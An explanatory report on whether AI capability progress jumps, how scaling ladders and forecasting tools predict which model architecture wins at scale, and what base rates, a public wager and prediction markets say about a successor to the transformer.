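Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of roughly 8. Progress sped up, but the score did not jump. The 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is almost exactly what would be expected at the newer rate. A jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate would be 150 points, several times the entire rise from GPT-4 to Astra.

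No known change of architecture clearly caused the faster rate. The best-documented change from that period is reasoning training, which changes how models are trained rather than their architecture. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated date for the break, but that date is uncertain because it was fitted to scattered scores. Mixture-of-experts models were also becoming more common during 2024, so architecture may have contributed. The index can't separate the effects of these two changes from each other, or from those of larger budgets and better data.

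Hybrids with linear attention and models with learned sparse attention spread through 2025 and 2026, and the index shows no further break. This is weak evidence about their value, because they mainly reduce the computation needed to process long texts, which an index of test scores mostly doesn't measure, and because outsiders don't know whether the closed models at the top of the index use them.

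The smoothness of Epoch's index is only modest evidence for Christiano's side of the larger dispute, though a jump of several years would have been strong evidence for Yudkowsky's. Averaging many tests hides jumps on individual ones, and developers work hard to improve on the tests that people watch. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that trends in measures people can game would often stay on track but lose their connection to real ability. Christiano expected no jumps in the measures people were tracking, and he expected Yudkowsky to point instead to new applications that nobody had considered before. Both sides therefore predicted a fairly smooth trend like Epoch's.

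## Can small experiments predict which architecture will win at scale?

Small experiments predict an architecture's loss well, but they are less reliable for predicting which architecture will win. Researchers have forecast loss to within half a percent at up to ten times the compute of the largest run used to fit the forecast. However, a good new architecture's advantage over an existing one is often no larger than the forecasting error. Loss also does not measure some abilities developers care about, such as finding one fact in a long document.

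### The scaling ladder

The usual method is a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a version of it as a public standard for testing new architectures:

1. Give the incumbent and the challenger the same training text, tokenizer and test text.
2. Choose several small budgets. Wang and colleagues use five, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.
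3. At each budget, train four to six models of different sizes, with more text for the smaller ones so that all use the same compute.
4. Tune the learning rate and batch size of each model, for example by trying four values of each.
5. Fit a scaling law to the best losses, separately for each architecture.
6. Extend both curves to larger budgets, and train one or two larger models to check the predictions.

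Tuning takes most of the compute. A single run at each of the five budgets would need 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP in total. Trying 16 combinations of settings on four to six model sizes multiplies this by 64 to 96, to about 10^22 FLOP. Wang and colleagues therefore also allow a lower-compute version that borrows the incumbent's settings and trains one model per budget. They recommend it only for small changes, since borrowed settings can make a good challenger look bad.

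The idea of using small experiments to predict which design will win at scale is over thirty years old. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described it in *Learning Curves* (1993), when training one network on a full dataset could take weeks. They warned against simply keeping the design that did best on a small sample, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three designs at 10,000 training examples is no longer the best above 15,000.

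They assumed that after training on l examples, the error is a + b/l^α on new examples and a − b/l^α on the training examples. The two errors add up to 2a, which gives a, the floor that the error on new examples approaches as l grows. The difference between them is 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and gives b and α. They tested this method on a larger version of the 1989 digit reader. From runs with up to 12,000 examples, they predicted that the larger version would make fewer than half as many errors as the original when trained on 60,000. The full training took three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

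Language-model developers can't use the same method to find the floor. Their models usually see each piece of text only once or a few times, so the errors on training text and new text are nearly equal. They have to infer the floor from how the loss curve bends, which is less certain.

### Small errors in the exponents

A ladder predicts the crossover point much less precisely than it predicts loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the challenger's reducible loss is 5% higher than the incumbent's at 10^19 FLOP, the middle of the ladder. The true exponents are 0.100 for the incumbent and 0.110 for the challenger. The challenger catches up when

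1.05 × (C/10^19)^(−0.010) = 1

which gives C = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows what researchers would predict if they measured the losses at 10^19 FLOP correctly but got the exponents slightly wrong.

| Incumbent's exponent | Challenger's exponent | Predicted crossover (FLOP) | Predicted gain at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 0.114 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 2.2 |
| 0.098 | 0.112 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1.6 |
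| 0.100 (true) | 0.110 (true) | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 |
| 0.102 | 0.108 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 0.93 |
| 0.104 | 0.106 | 4 × 10^29 | 0.71 |
| 0.106 | 0.104 | Never | 0.55 |

Errors of about 2% in the two exponents can move the crossover point by a factor of 26, and errors of about 4% can move it by a factor of 300 million. The predicted gain at a given budget varies much less, so it is a more useful forecast. But in half of these cases, the predicted gain is still on the wrong side of 1, which means the wrong architecture is forecast to win.

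Errors this small are hard to avoid. Changing an exponent by 0.002 changes the reducible loss at either end of the ladder by about 0.5%, or about 0.15% of the total loss if a third of the loss is reducible. Wang and colleagues' fitted formulas differ from their measurements by about 0.25% on average, although fitting many runs at once cancels some of this error. A wrong estimate of the floor could distort the prediction more. If the challenger has a steeper curve but a slightly higher floor, the curves can cross twice, with the challenger ahead only between the crossings.

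The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the formula. The usual formula adds one term for model size to another for data. Wang and colleagues raise this sum to a further power, which they fit along with the other constants. They cite an earlier study that tested both versions on models larger than those in the fit. The extra power reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on one set of runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another.

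Wang and colleagues then checked their forecasts on the hybrid architecture of Qwen3.5 and the architecture of OLMo 3, an open model that alternates sliding-window and full attention. They froze the fitted formulas and trained two larger models of each kind, with 2 to 10 times the ladder's largest budget. All four predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss.

That is accurate for a single architecture but less so for comparing two. The predictions were too high for the hybrid and too low for the other design, so the errors add up in a comparison. The predicted gap in loss would be off by about 0.0125 for the smaller run of each design and about 0.020 for the larger. Doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 0.074 in these runs, so these errors are equivalent to using about 12% and 21% more compute. Kimi Linear's reported 1.16× compute gain over full attention lies between the two.

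### Ten designs at five sizes

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early comparison of how different architectures scale. It covered over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The designs included the ordinary transformer, mixtures of experts, looped transformers, linear attention and convolutions. Every model trained for about 520,000 steps on the same text.

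The table gives the loss of six designs. The parameter counts are for the ordinary transformer. The other designs' counts differ somewhat, but the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, has up to ten times as many parameters. The last column gives the largest model of each design's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Design | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion | SuperGLUE |
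|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 78.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 75.2 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer (fixed mixing of positions) | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 58.9 |
| Performer (linear attention) | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 52.4 |

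The rankings changed with size. The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size but worse at every larger one. The convolutional design was almost level with the transformer at first but fell far behind as size increased. The Performer's loss fell by only about 3% between 223 million and 738 million parameters, while the transformer's fell by 8%. When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's loss against compute, the ordinary transformer had one of the steepest slopes, 0.54. They advised developers to be careful about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive run.

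Developers who relied on Tay and colleagues' slopes would also have rejected an architecture that later succeeded. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope of 0.23, less than half the transformer's, yet by 2025 most leading open-weight models were mixtures of experts. Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they scaled up the largest Switch model poorly, and that this one model lowers the slope a lot. Transformers with gated linear units also had a lower slope (0.49) than the original transformer, and a version of these units is now standard.

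Tay and colleagues left out several parts of a modern ladder. They trained all models with the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps, so they neither tuned each design nor divided compute sensibly between model size and data. Their general conclusion, that a comparison at one size can mislead, is better supported than their ranking of particular designs.

### What later comparisons found

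Newer hybrids scale much more like the transformer than the Performer did. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares seven architectures by fitting scaling laws to models of three sizes and checking them on a larger fourth size. At 480 million parameters, the predicted losses of all the hybrids nearly match those of full attention, whatever the amount of training text. If the curves are this close, a ladder based on loss can't show which architecture will win.

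*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a larger controlled comparison, found a modest advantage for a hybrid with 7 billion parameters over Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding transformer. After the main stage of training, the hybrid was ahead by 3 to 4 points on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind by more than 2 points on code and general questions. After a further stage on selected data, it was ahead in every category, so the ranking on code changed during training at a fixed model size.

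Small comparisons based on test scores may be too noisy to show useful differences. *Physics of Language Models* reports that with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for university research, variation between random seeds hid most differences between architectures. A later part of the same work describes 64 runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, in which the work's small layer for mixing neighbouring tokens improved transformers in every setting. With this layer, the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on a knowledge test. Loss is usually less noisy than test scores, so a well-tuned ladder might have detected this gain earlier.

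The same runs show that a ranking can depend on another component. Gated DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule to correct its memory, beat the simpler gated linear attention at every size. When both had the layer that mixes neighbouring tokens, the lead almost disappeared. A developer who ran a ladder with only the original versions would have correctly predicted that Gated DeltaNet would win, but might have wrongly concluded that the delta rule was the reason.

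### Two forecasting tools from 2026

Some researchers are trying to improve on the simple scaling law. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use a formula whose slope can change. With one variable and one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c)·(1 + (x^g/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

where y might be loss and x compute. When x^g is far below d, the large bracket is close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary scaling law with exponent c. When x^g is far above d, the exponent is c + g. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is. The full formula allows several bends and several variables, such as model size, data and learning rate.

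Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger, held-out ones. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the usual formulas and simpler versions of the same formula on 14 of 23 image-recognition tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. In one set of language models, its typical error in predicting loss was about 0.8% for transformers and 0.5% for recurrent networks, compared with 7% and 3% for the usual formula.

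The formula can't predict a bend that lies far beyond the data, because measurements below the bend contain almost no information about d or g. Caballero and colleagues confirmed this with a noise-free simulation, so more careful measurement would not solve the problem. This seriously limits the formula's use for a new architecture, whose curve might steepen or flatten only in runs that nobody has tried.

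*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network that learns from the training histories of published language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new model, the network uses the test scores from the first 20% of training and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

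On 66 tests, the network's average error was 2.04 percentage points. The usual method, which converts loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve, had an average error of 3.29 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss. The network correctly predicted which of two training configurations would finish with the better score 75.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the usual method and 50% for guessing.

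Neither group tested its tool on a kind of architecture that was left out of the fit. Caballero and colleagues cover vision transformers, residual networks, MLP-Mixers and recurrent language models, but they fit a separate curve to each. Hu and colleagues left out some random seeds, training data, tests and a whole family of models, Pythia, but the Pythia models are also transformers. Both tools can extend measurements of an architecture already in training, but the results don't show that either can predict how well an untried one will work.

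### Why a good loss forecast can miss important abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict from the few words before them. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on recalling an exact detail from much earlier in the text, and a new design's loss on those tokens is 1.0 higher. Its average loss rises by only 0.01, which is 0.4% of a loss of 2.5. Even an excellent scaling forecast could miss this difference, but users with long documents would notice it.

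*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found that hybrids with nearly the same ordinary loss differed widely on a measure that counts only tokens that depend on distant text. The gaps shrank with more training, so a small experiment can also exaggerate a weakness that would mostly disappear in a full run.

For models with no full attention, the weakness persists at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* reports linear-attention and state-space models that matched or beat transformers on the average of 13 standard tests. But when asked for a birth year stated somewhere in about 500 tokens of text, every one of them did worse than transformers of the same size. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the largest MLP-Mixer and a transformer with 738 million parameters both had a loss of 1.61, but the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the transformer scored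 78.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that designs without attention have trouble with tasks that require comparing two passages.

Some abilities don't show up in small models. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model of each of their two architectures on 150 billion tokens. The models scored 27.0% and 25.2% on multiple-choice science questions, about what they would get by guessing among four answers. After training on another 10 billion tokens of different data, they scored 51.3% and 43.8%. Wang and colleagues had tuned the training recipe only for the hybrid, so the final scores aren't a fair comparison of the architectures. Still, testing the models on these questions before the additional training could not have revealed the later gap.

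Reinforcement learning results are even harder to forecast, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. Small models may never solve the tasks that matter, so a small experiment may give no result to extrapolate. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 13%, though their loss on those steps would differ by only about 0.01. Problems with numerical precision, such as those MiniMax had with its linear hybrid, may also appear only during reinforcement learning.

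One remedy is to test the abilities directly, on artificial tasks simple enough for small models. *Physics of Language Models* uses such tasks in recall and multi-step reasoning to compare models with fewer than 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost of a large run. The tasks showed that the layer mixing neighbouring tokens helps and that the linear models are weak at retrieval. The larger runs later largely confirmed both findings.

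These results are encouraging, but they come from one research programme, which designed the exercises, the new layer and some of the tests used to confirm the results. The exercises also predict only which design is better, not by how much. And they cover only weaknesses that somebody has thought to test. MiniMax's hybrid, for example, had a weakness that its developers' tests missed.

### How far ahead forecasts have worked

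Most of the published checks cover five to ten times the compute or data used in the fit.

| Forecast | What the fit used | What it predicted | Multiple | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | Up to 12,000 images | 60,000 images | 5 times the data | Small |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 10^20 FLOP | 2 to 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 to 10 times the compute | Up to 0.5% of loss |
| Wang and colleagues, with far more text per parameter | Up to 10^20 FLOP | About 10^21 FLOP | About 10 times the compute | 0.6% to 1.5% of loss |
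| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of a run | The rest of the run | Up to 5 times the compute | 2.04 points of accuracy |

Caballero and colleagues also predicted results at ten times the scale in several dimensions at once, but only for a toy problem. Wang and colleagues' errors were larger when they trained a small model for much longer than the models in the ladder, and the best learning rate for the hybrid was 3.6 times the predicted one. Developers often train this way to make a model cheaper to run, so the lower error of 0.5% may not apply to their products.

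In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, the longest extrapolation among well-known forecasts. This shows that a scaling law can hold across a very large increase in compute when the architecture and training methods stay the same. But the forecast covered only one design, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

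A flagship run of 10^26 FLOP uses a million times as much compute as the largest run in Wang and colleagues' ladder, and nobody has publicly shown that a comparison between two architectures holds over such a range. A developer with enough compute can avoid extrapolating that far by adding larger runs to the ladder, each with about ten times the compute of the last, and refitting the curves each time. Each forecast then only has to be right for the next tenfold increase. University researchers usually can't afford those larger runs, so they have to rely on the long extrapolation.

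## What do base rates, wagers and prediction markets say about the next architecture?

Simple base rates give roughly a one-in-four chance that someone will invent a successor to the transformer within three years, but the figure ranges from 8% to 60% depending on which past advances count. Forecasters on public sites have mostly expected the transformer to keep its lead from one year to the next, and so far they appear to have been right. Much of their remaining disagreement may be about what the word "transformer" covers.

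Base rates and public forecasts are cruder than scaling ladders, but they also cover designs that nobody has proposed yet, which a ladder cannot test.

### The Lindy estimate

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Scott Alexander applies it to architectures in his Astral Codex Ten essay, in reply to people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away.

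Suppose an incumbent will last T years in total, and we look at it after a years. If there is nothing special about the moment we look, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The incumbent lasts at least another t years only if a/T is at most a/(a + t), which has a probability of a/(a + t). The chance of replacement within t years is therefore

t/(a + t)

This formula gives Alexander's figures, though he doesn't write it out. He counts the transformer as nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

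Which age to use depends on what one thinks is missing. Alexander writes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander says both should give a 25% chance that the necessary advance will arrive within three to five years.

For a nine-year-old architecture, the estimated chance of replacement reaches 75% only after another 27 years and 90% after another 81.

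The same formula follows from a different assumption, that advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate r. The chance of seeing none in a years is then e^(−ra). If we treat all values of r as equally likely beforehand and average over them, the chance of a further t years without one is a/(a + t). So a constant-rate forecast gives the Lindy estimate when the only evidence is the time since the last advance.

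### Which advances count

Alexander's list of landmarks provides more evidence than a single gap does. The landmarks are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron, which has at least one layer between its input and output (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024).

If advances arrive at a known rate r, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The table compares several ways of using the list, taking 1955 as the starting date and 2026 as the present.

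| Method | Within three years | Within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy, last advance in 2017 | 25% | 50% |
| Lindy, last advance in 2024 | 60% | 82% |
| Constant rate, five advances since 1955 | 19% | 47% |
| Constant rate, three advances since 2010 | 43% | 82% |
| Constant rate, only the perceptron and the transformer since 1955 | 8% | 22% |

Dating the last advance to 2024 more than doubles the three-year estimate, but it also turns the question into one about AI methods in general, because reasoning training is a change in how models are trained. For a forecast of architecture, 2017 is the better date.

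The 8% estimate has the opposite problem, because Alexander's list leaves out convolutional networks, the LSTM and residual networks. Adding them to the perceptron and the transformer gives five new architectures in 71 years, which brings the chance back to 19% within three years. Adding mixtures of experts and state-space layers would raise it further. There is no neutral rule for where to stop, so a forecaster who already expects a breakthrough can easily find a list that supports that forecast.

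### Objections to the Lindy estimate

The Lindy formula can be right on average but of little use in a particular case. Suppose somebody asks every month during a gap between two advances whether the next one will arrive within a third of the time that has passed since the last. The answer will be yes only in the last quarter of the gap, so 25% is the right frequency however long the gap is. But nine years after the 1967 landmark, the formula would have given a 50% chance of another by 1985, and the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The 25% figure also depends on asking at regular intervals, and people ask more often when challengers are in the news.

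Research effort may be a better measure of an architecture's age than calendar time, because far more people now work on AI. If research effort doubled every three years (an invented rate), the next three years would contain 8/7 as much research as the previous nine. Measuring age by effort would then raise the estimated chance of replacement within three years from 25% to 8/15, or 53%.

Harder problems would have the opposite effect. If each unit of effort also became half as productive every three years, the two effects would cancel and the estimate would return to 25%. Alexander thinks they usually roughly cancel, which keeps the time between advances about constant. He expects AI to advance faster because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly contribute. He therefore treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

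His argument is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law. If advances come at fairly constant intervals, another becomes more likely the longer we wait, but under Lindy's law it becomes less likely. The chance over the next year is 10% when an architecture is nine years old and 5% when it is nineteen. The evidence on whether innovations are getting harder is also mixed, since the compute behind published ones may have grown only because budgets did.

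The estimate also assumes that we would recognize a successor as soon as it appeared, but recognition can take years. The transformer's successor might already exist in a paper from 2025. If it takes about two years to recognize an important architecture, we can only be confident that none appeared between 2017 and 2024. The formula then uses an age of seven years and gives a 5/12, or 42%, chance that a successor appears between 2024 and 2029. That 42% includes the chance that the successor has already been published and mostly ignored.

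According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would bet that another architecture exists that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Even if he is right, researchers may not find it soon.

A 25% chance of *some* successor is compatible with a tiny chance for any particular design, since few proposed designs succeed. That smaller chance is the better starting point for judging an exciting paper about a new architecture.

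### The wager between Frankle and Rush

Two researchers have a public bet on this question. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it would not.

Rush explained his side of the bet in an October 2022 podcast interview with Potts (2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that Albert Gu worked on before co-developing Mamba. He had also given a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core structure was the same in every important way. He wondered whether that would still be true five years later. The bet follows a tradition of long-term wagers between academics, and Rush mentioned no stakes.

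With more than four years of the bet left, he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He thought that better architectures might well exist, but that anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead and avoid major changes. He also feared that the hardware lottery would increasingly favour the transformer. He said the wager was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

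The Lindy formula would have given him better odds. The transformer was 5.3 years old at the time of the interview, and the deadline was 4.2 years away, so the chance of a comparable advance by then was about 44%. The advance would also have had to lead on most benchmarks by the deadline, which is a stricter condition.

As of December 2026, with weeks left in the bet, Frankle is very likely to win. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks. Hybrids have advanced since the bet began, but they keep some attention layers, and most people would probably call them transformer-like. The main uncertainty is that the architectures of the leading closed models are secret, so the two men might have to settle the bet on reasonable assumptions.

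Even a complete description of the winning model might not settle the wager. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as different enough from a transformer, Rush was unsure. He said that a diffusion model can consist mostly of transformer blocks and that he would have to discuss the question with Frankle.

### Why two forecasting sites disagreed

Metaculus and Manifold both have questions with the same deadline as the bet. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates. Manifold's users trade shares with play money, and the price of a share that pays out if the answer is yes serves as the probability.

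Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), by the users will_aldred and elifland, opened in May 2024. Its forecast was 72% that October, 90% at one point in 2025 and 98% late that year. Forecasts on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the wording of the bet, were far less certain. The table also gives the Lindy chance that no comparable advance would arrive between each date and the deadline.

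| Date | Lindy | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 77% | 72% | – |
| August 2025 | 86% | – | 56% |
| Late 2025 | 88% | 98% | – |
| April 2026 | 93% | – | 64% |

Uncertainty about wording could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose Manifold's traders agreed with Metaculus's forecasters that a model with no resemblance to a transformer had only a 2% chance of leading. To reach 64%, the traders would also need to see a 34% chance that a hybrid would lead and the judges would exclude it. They would get that 34% if they thought a hybrid was 68% likely to lead and the judges were equally likely to exclude it or count it.

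The ruling was unclear. One trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and Rush replied that they count as transformers as long as the experts do. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which the market's terms don't mention. In a separate online discussion, one commenter thought Frankle was almost certain to win because state-space models are mathematically close to linear attention, so even their success might count as a win for something transformer-like.

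But other markets suggest that wording was only part of the explanation. On the same day in April 2026, Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* gave a 90% chance that the best system on that mathematics test before 2027 would have a transformer-based architecture, a phrase about as vague as "transformer-like". That month, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gave only a 15% chance, though its deadline was a year later. The second market also covers vision and other fields, so the two prices don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

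The AI researcher Leo Gao's Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, is a cleaner test. It would resolve to yes if the best language model was still recognizable as a modified transformer, and to no only if that model differed from a transformer at least as much as a transformer differs from a recurrent network. A tie would count as yes. These terms favour yes and leave much less doubt about how to count hybrids. Even so, the market stood at 68% in December 2024, 17 points below the 85% that Metaculus forecasters had recently given on a similar question. The later gap was twice as large, at 34 points.

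Thin trading probably explains much of the rest. The market on the bet had 126 traders in August 2025 and 129 eight months later, so the price may mostly reflect old opinions. In April 2026, a correct bet at 64% would have earned a 56% profit in less than nine months, but only in play money. One trader sold their shares in "no" because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Metaculus had only 19 forecasters on its question, so its 98% also deserves some caution.

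### How earlier forecasts scored

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Two questions about the transformer had deadlines around the end of 2025. One is Gao's Manifold market, which stood at 97% in mid-December 2025. The other is Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, which the user Matthew_Barnett posted in July 2020. No known leading model at the end of 2025 had departed from the transformer, so the scores below treat yes as the correct answer to both.

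A third, much bolder forecast came from a mid-2025 online essay, which argued that AI safety researchers paid too much attention to language models and not enough to small networks that keep learning as they run. Its main example was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters that had done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI puzzles. The essay gave a probability of about 75% that this line of research would produce a new model before 1 February 2026 that matched GPT-4's language abilities with at least ten times fewer parameters. The forecast excluded models adapted or distilled from a transformer.

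No such model is known to have appeared by the deadline. A play-money market on the prediction had stood at 12% soon after publication and at 9% later.

| Forecast | Date | Probability given to what happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's market | December 2024 | 68% | 0.10 |
| Lindy, for the same deadline | December 2024 | 88% | 0.01 |
| Metaculus, December 2025 question | October 2024 | 85% | 0.02 |
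| Gao's market | December 2025 | 97% | 0.001 |
| The essay on small networks | Mid-2025 | 25% | 0.56 |
| The market on the essay's prediction | Mid-2025 | 88% | 0.01 |

The Lindy formula did as well as the forecasters and better than Gao's market, using no information about AI except the date of one paper. This is only weak evidence in its favour. All of these forecasts covered the same period, in which the transformer remained dominant, so they amount to little more than one observation. A person who predicted "no change" every year since 2017 would have an excellent record but would still fail to predict the transformer's replacement.

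The essay shows more about where such forecasts go wrong. Its critics could object without knowing whether small recurrent networks could eventually succeed. Some thought six months was too short, one asked how often promising architectures go on to work at scale, and others looked at how the puzzle results had come about. The organization behind the puzzles soon found that an ordinary transformer in the same set-up did about as well. The author then lowered his confidence in the specific prediction but kept his broader view, which the deadline didn't test, that this kind of research could produce a surprise.

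One critic also noticed that the prediction was easier to satisfy than it looked. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, and openly available models with about 70 billion already seemed roughly as good, so a model could meet the size requirement without any new architecture. Whether the prediction came true would then depend almost entirely on whether the model was "inspired by" the right research, which is a matter of opinion.

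### What a good question must specify

The trader who opened the market on the essay's prediction later created a broader one on Manifold, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, about whether this will happen by the end of 2026. The new design has to differ meaningfully from a transformer that generates text one token at a time, be significantly better in some important respect, and roughly match such transformers on most other tasks. Text diffusion counts, as does a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components, but mixtures of experts don't.

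The price fell from 46% in August 2025 to 39% in September and 28% in May 2026. Even with these criteria, traders disagreed about whether Mamba-3 already qualified. One trader, apparently an AI agent, put the chance of a yes at 75% because of Mamba-3, and another told it to reread the criteria. A strong hybrid could resolve both this market and Frankle and Rush's bet to yes, because it could count as a significant fusion in the market and a transformer-like model in the bet.

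Counting layers is more precise, but the result depends on what counts as attention. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 44% in February 2026, counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, is the main way it moves information between tokens. Kimi K3 qualifies because all its token-mixing layers use full or linear attention. If only full attention counted, 26% of those layers would qualify and Kimi K3 would not be a transformer. Nemotron 3 Nano mostly uses Mamba-2 layers, so its classification would depend on whether the judge accepts a state-space layer as a variant of attention.

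A prediction market can define an architecture precisely and still depend on a subjective choice of model. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components that a transformer-like model must have, but its creator alone decides which model is the most capable. The market stood at 63% in October 2025, with ten traders.

These cases suggest that a useful question about the next architecture should settle several points in advance:

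- It should say which operations count as attention and how large a share of the layers must use them. The writer can check the definition by applying it to existing models, such as Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 and a text-diffusion model.
- It should name a milestone, such as a first win or general adoption.
- "Most benchmarks" should give way to a named test or index, with a rule for ties and for what happens if the test stops running.
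- The question needs a rule for secret architectures. It could consider only models with published designs, or count an undisclosed model as no change.
- If a developer converts an existing transformer, as Subquadratic did, the question should say whether the result counts as a new architecture.
- The wording should stay fixed after trading starts. The market on significant advances began with "different from a transformer" and later changed this to "different from an auto-regressive transformer", which made it easier for a diffusion model to qualify.

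For example, forecasters could predict whether, in the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index on 31 December 2028, fewer than one in ten token-mixing layers will let a token draw directly on individual earlier tokens. Full and sparse attention layers would count as doing this, while linear attention and state-space layers would not. The answer would be no if Kimi K3 or Jamba were the leader, and yes if Falcon Mamba were. The question would miss a breakthrough that a company kept secret, but anyone with the model's files could check the answer.
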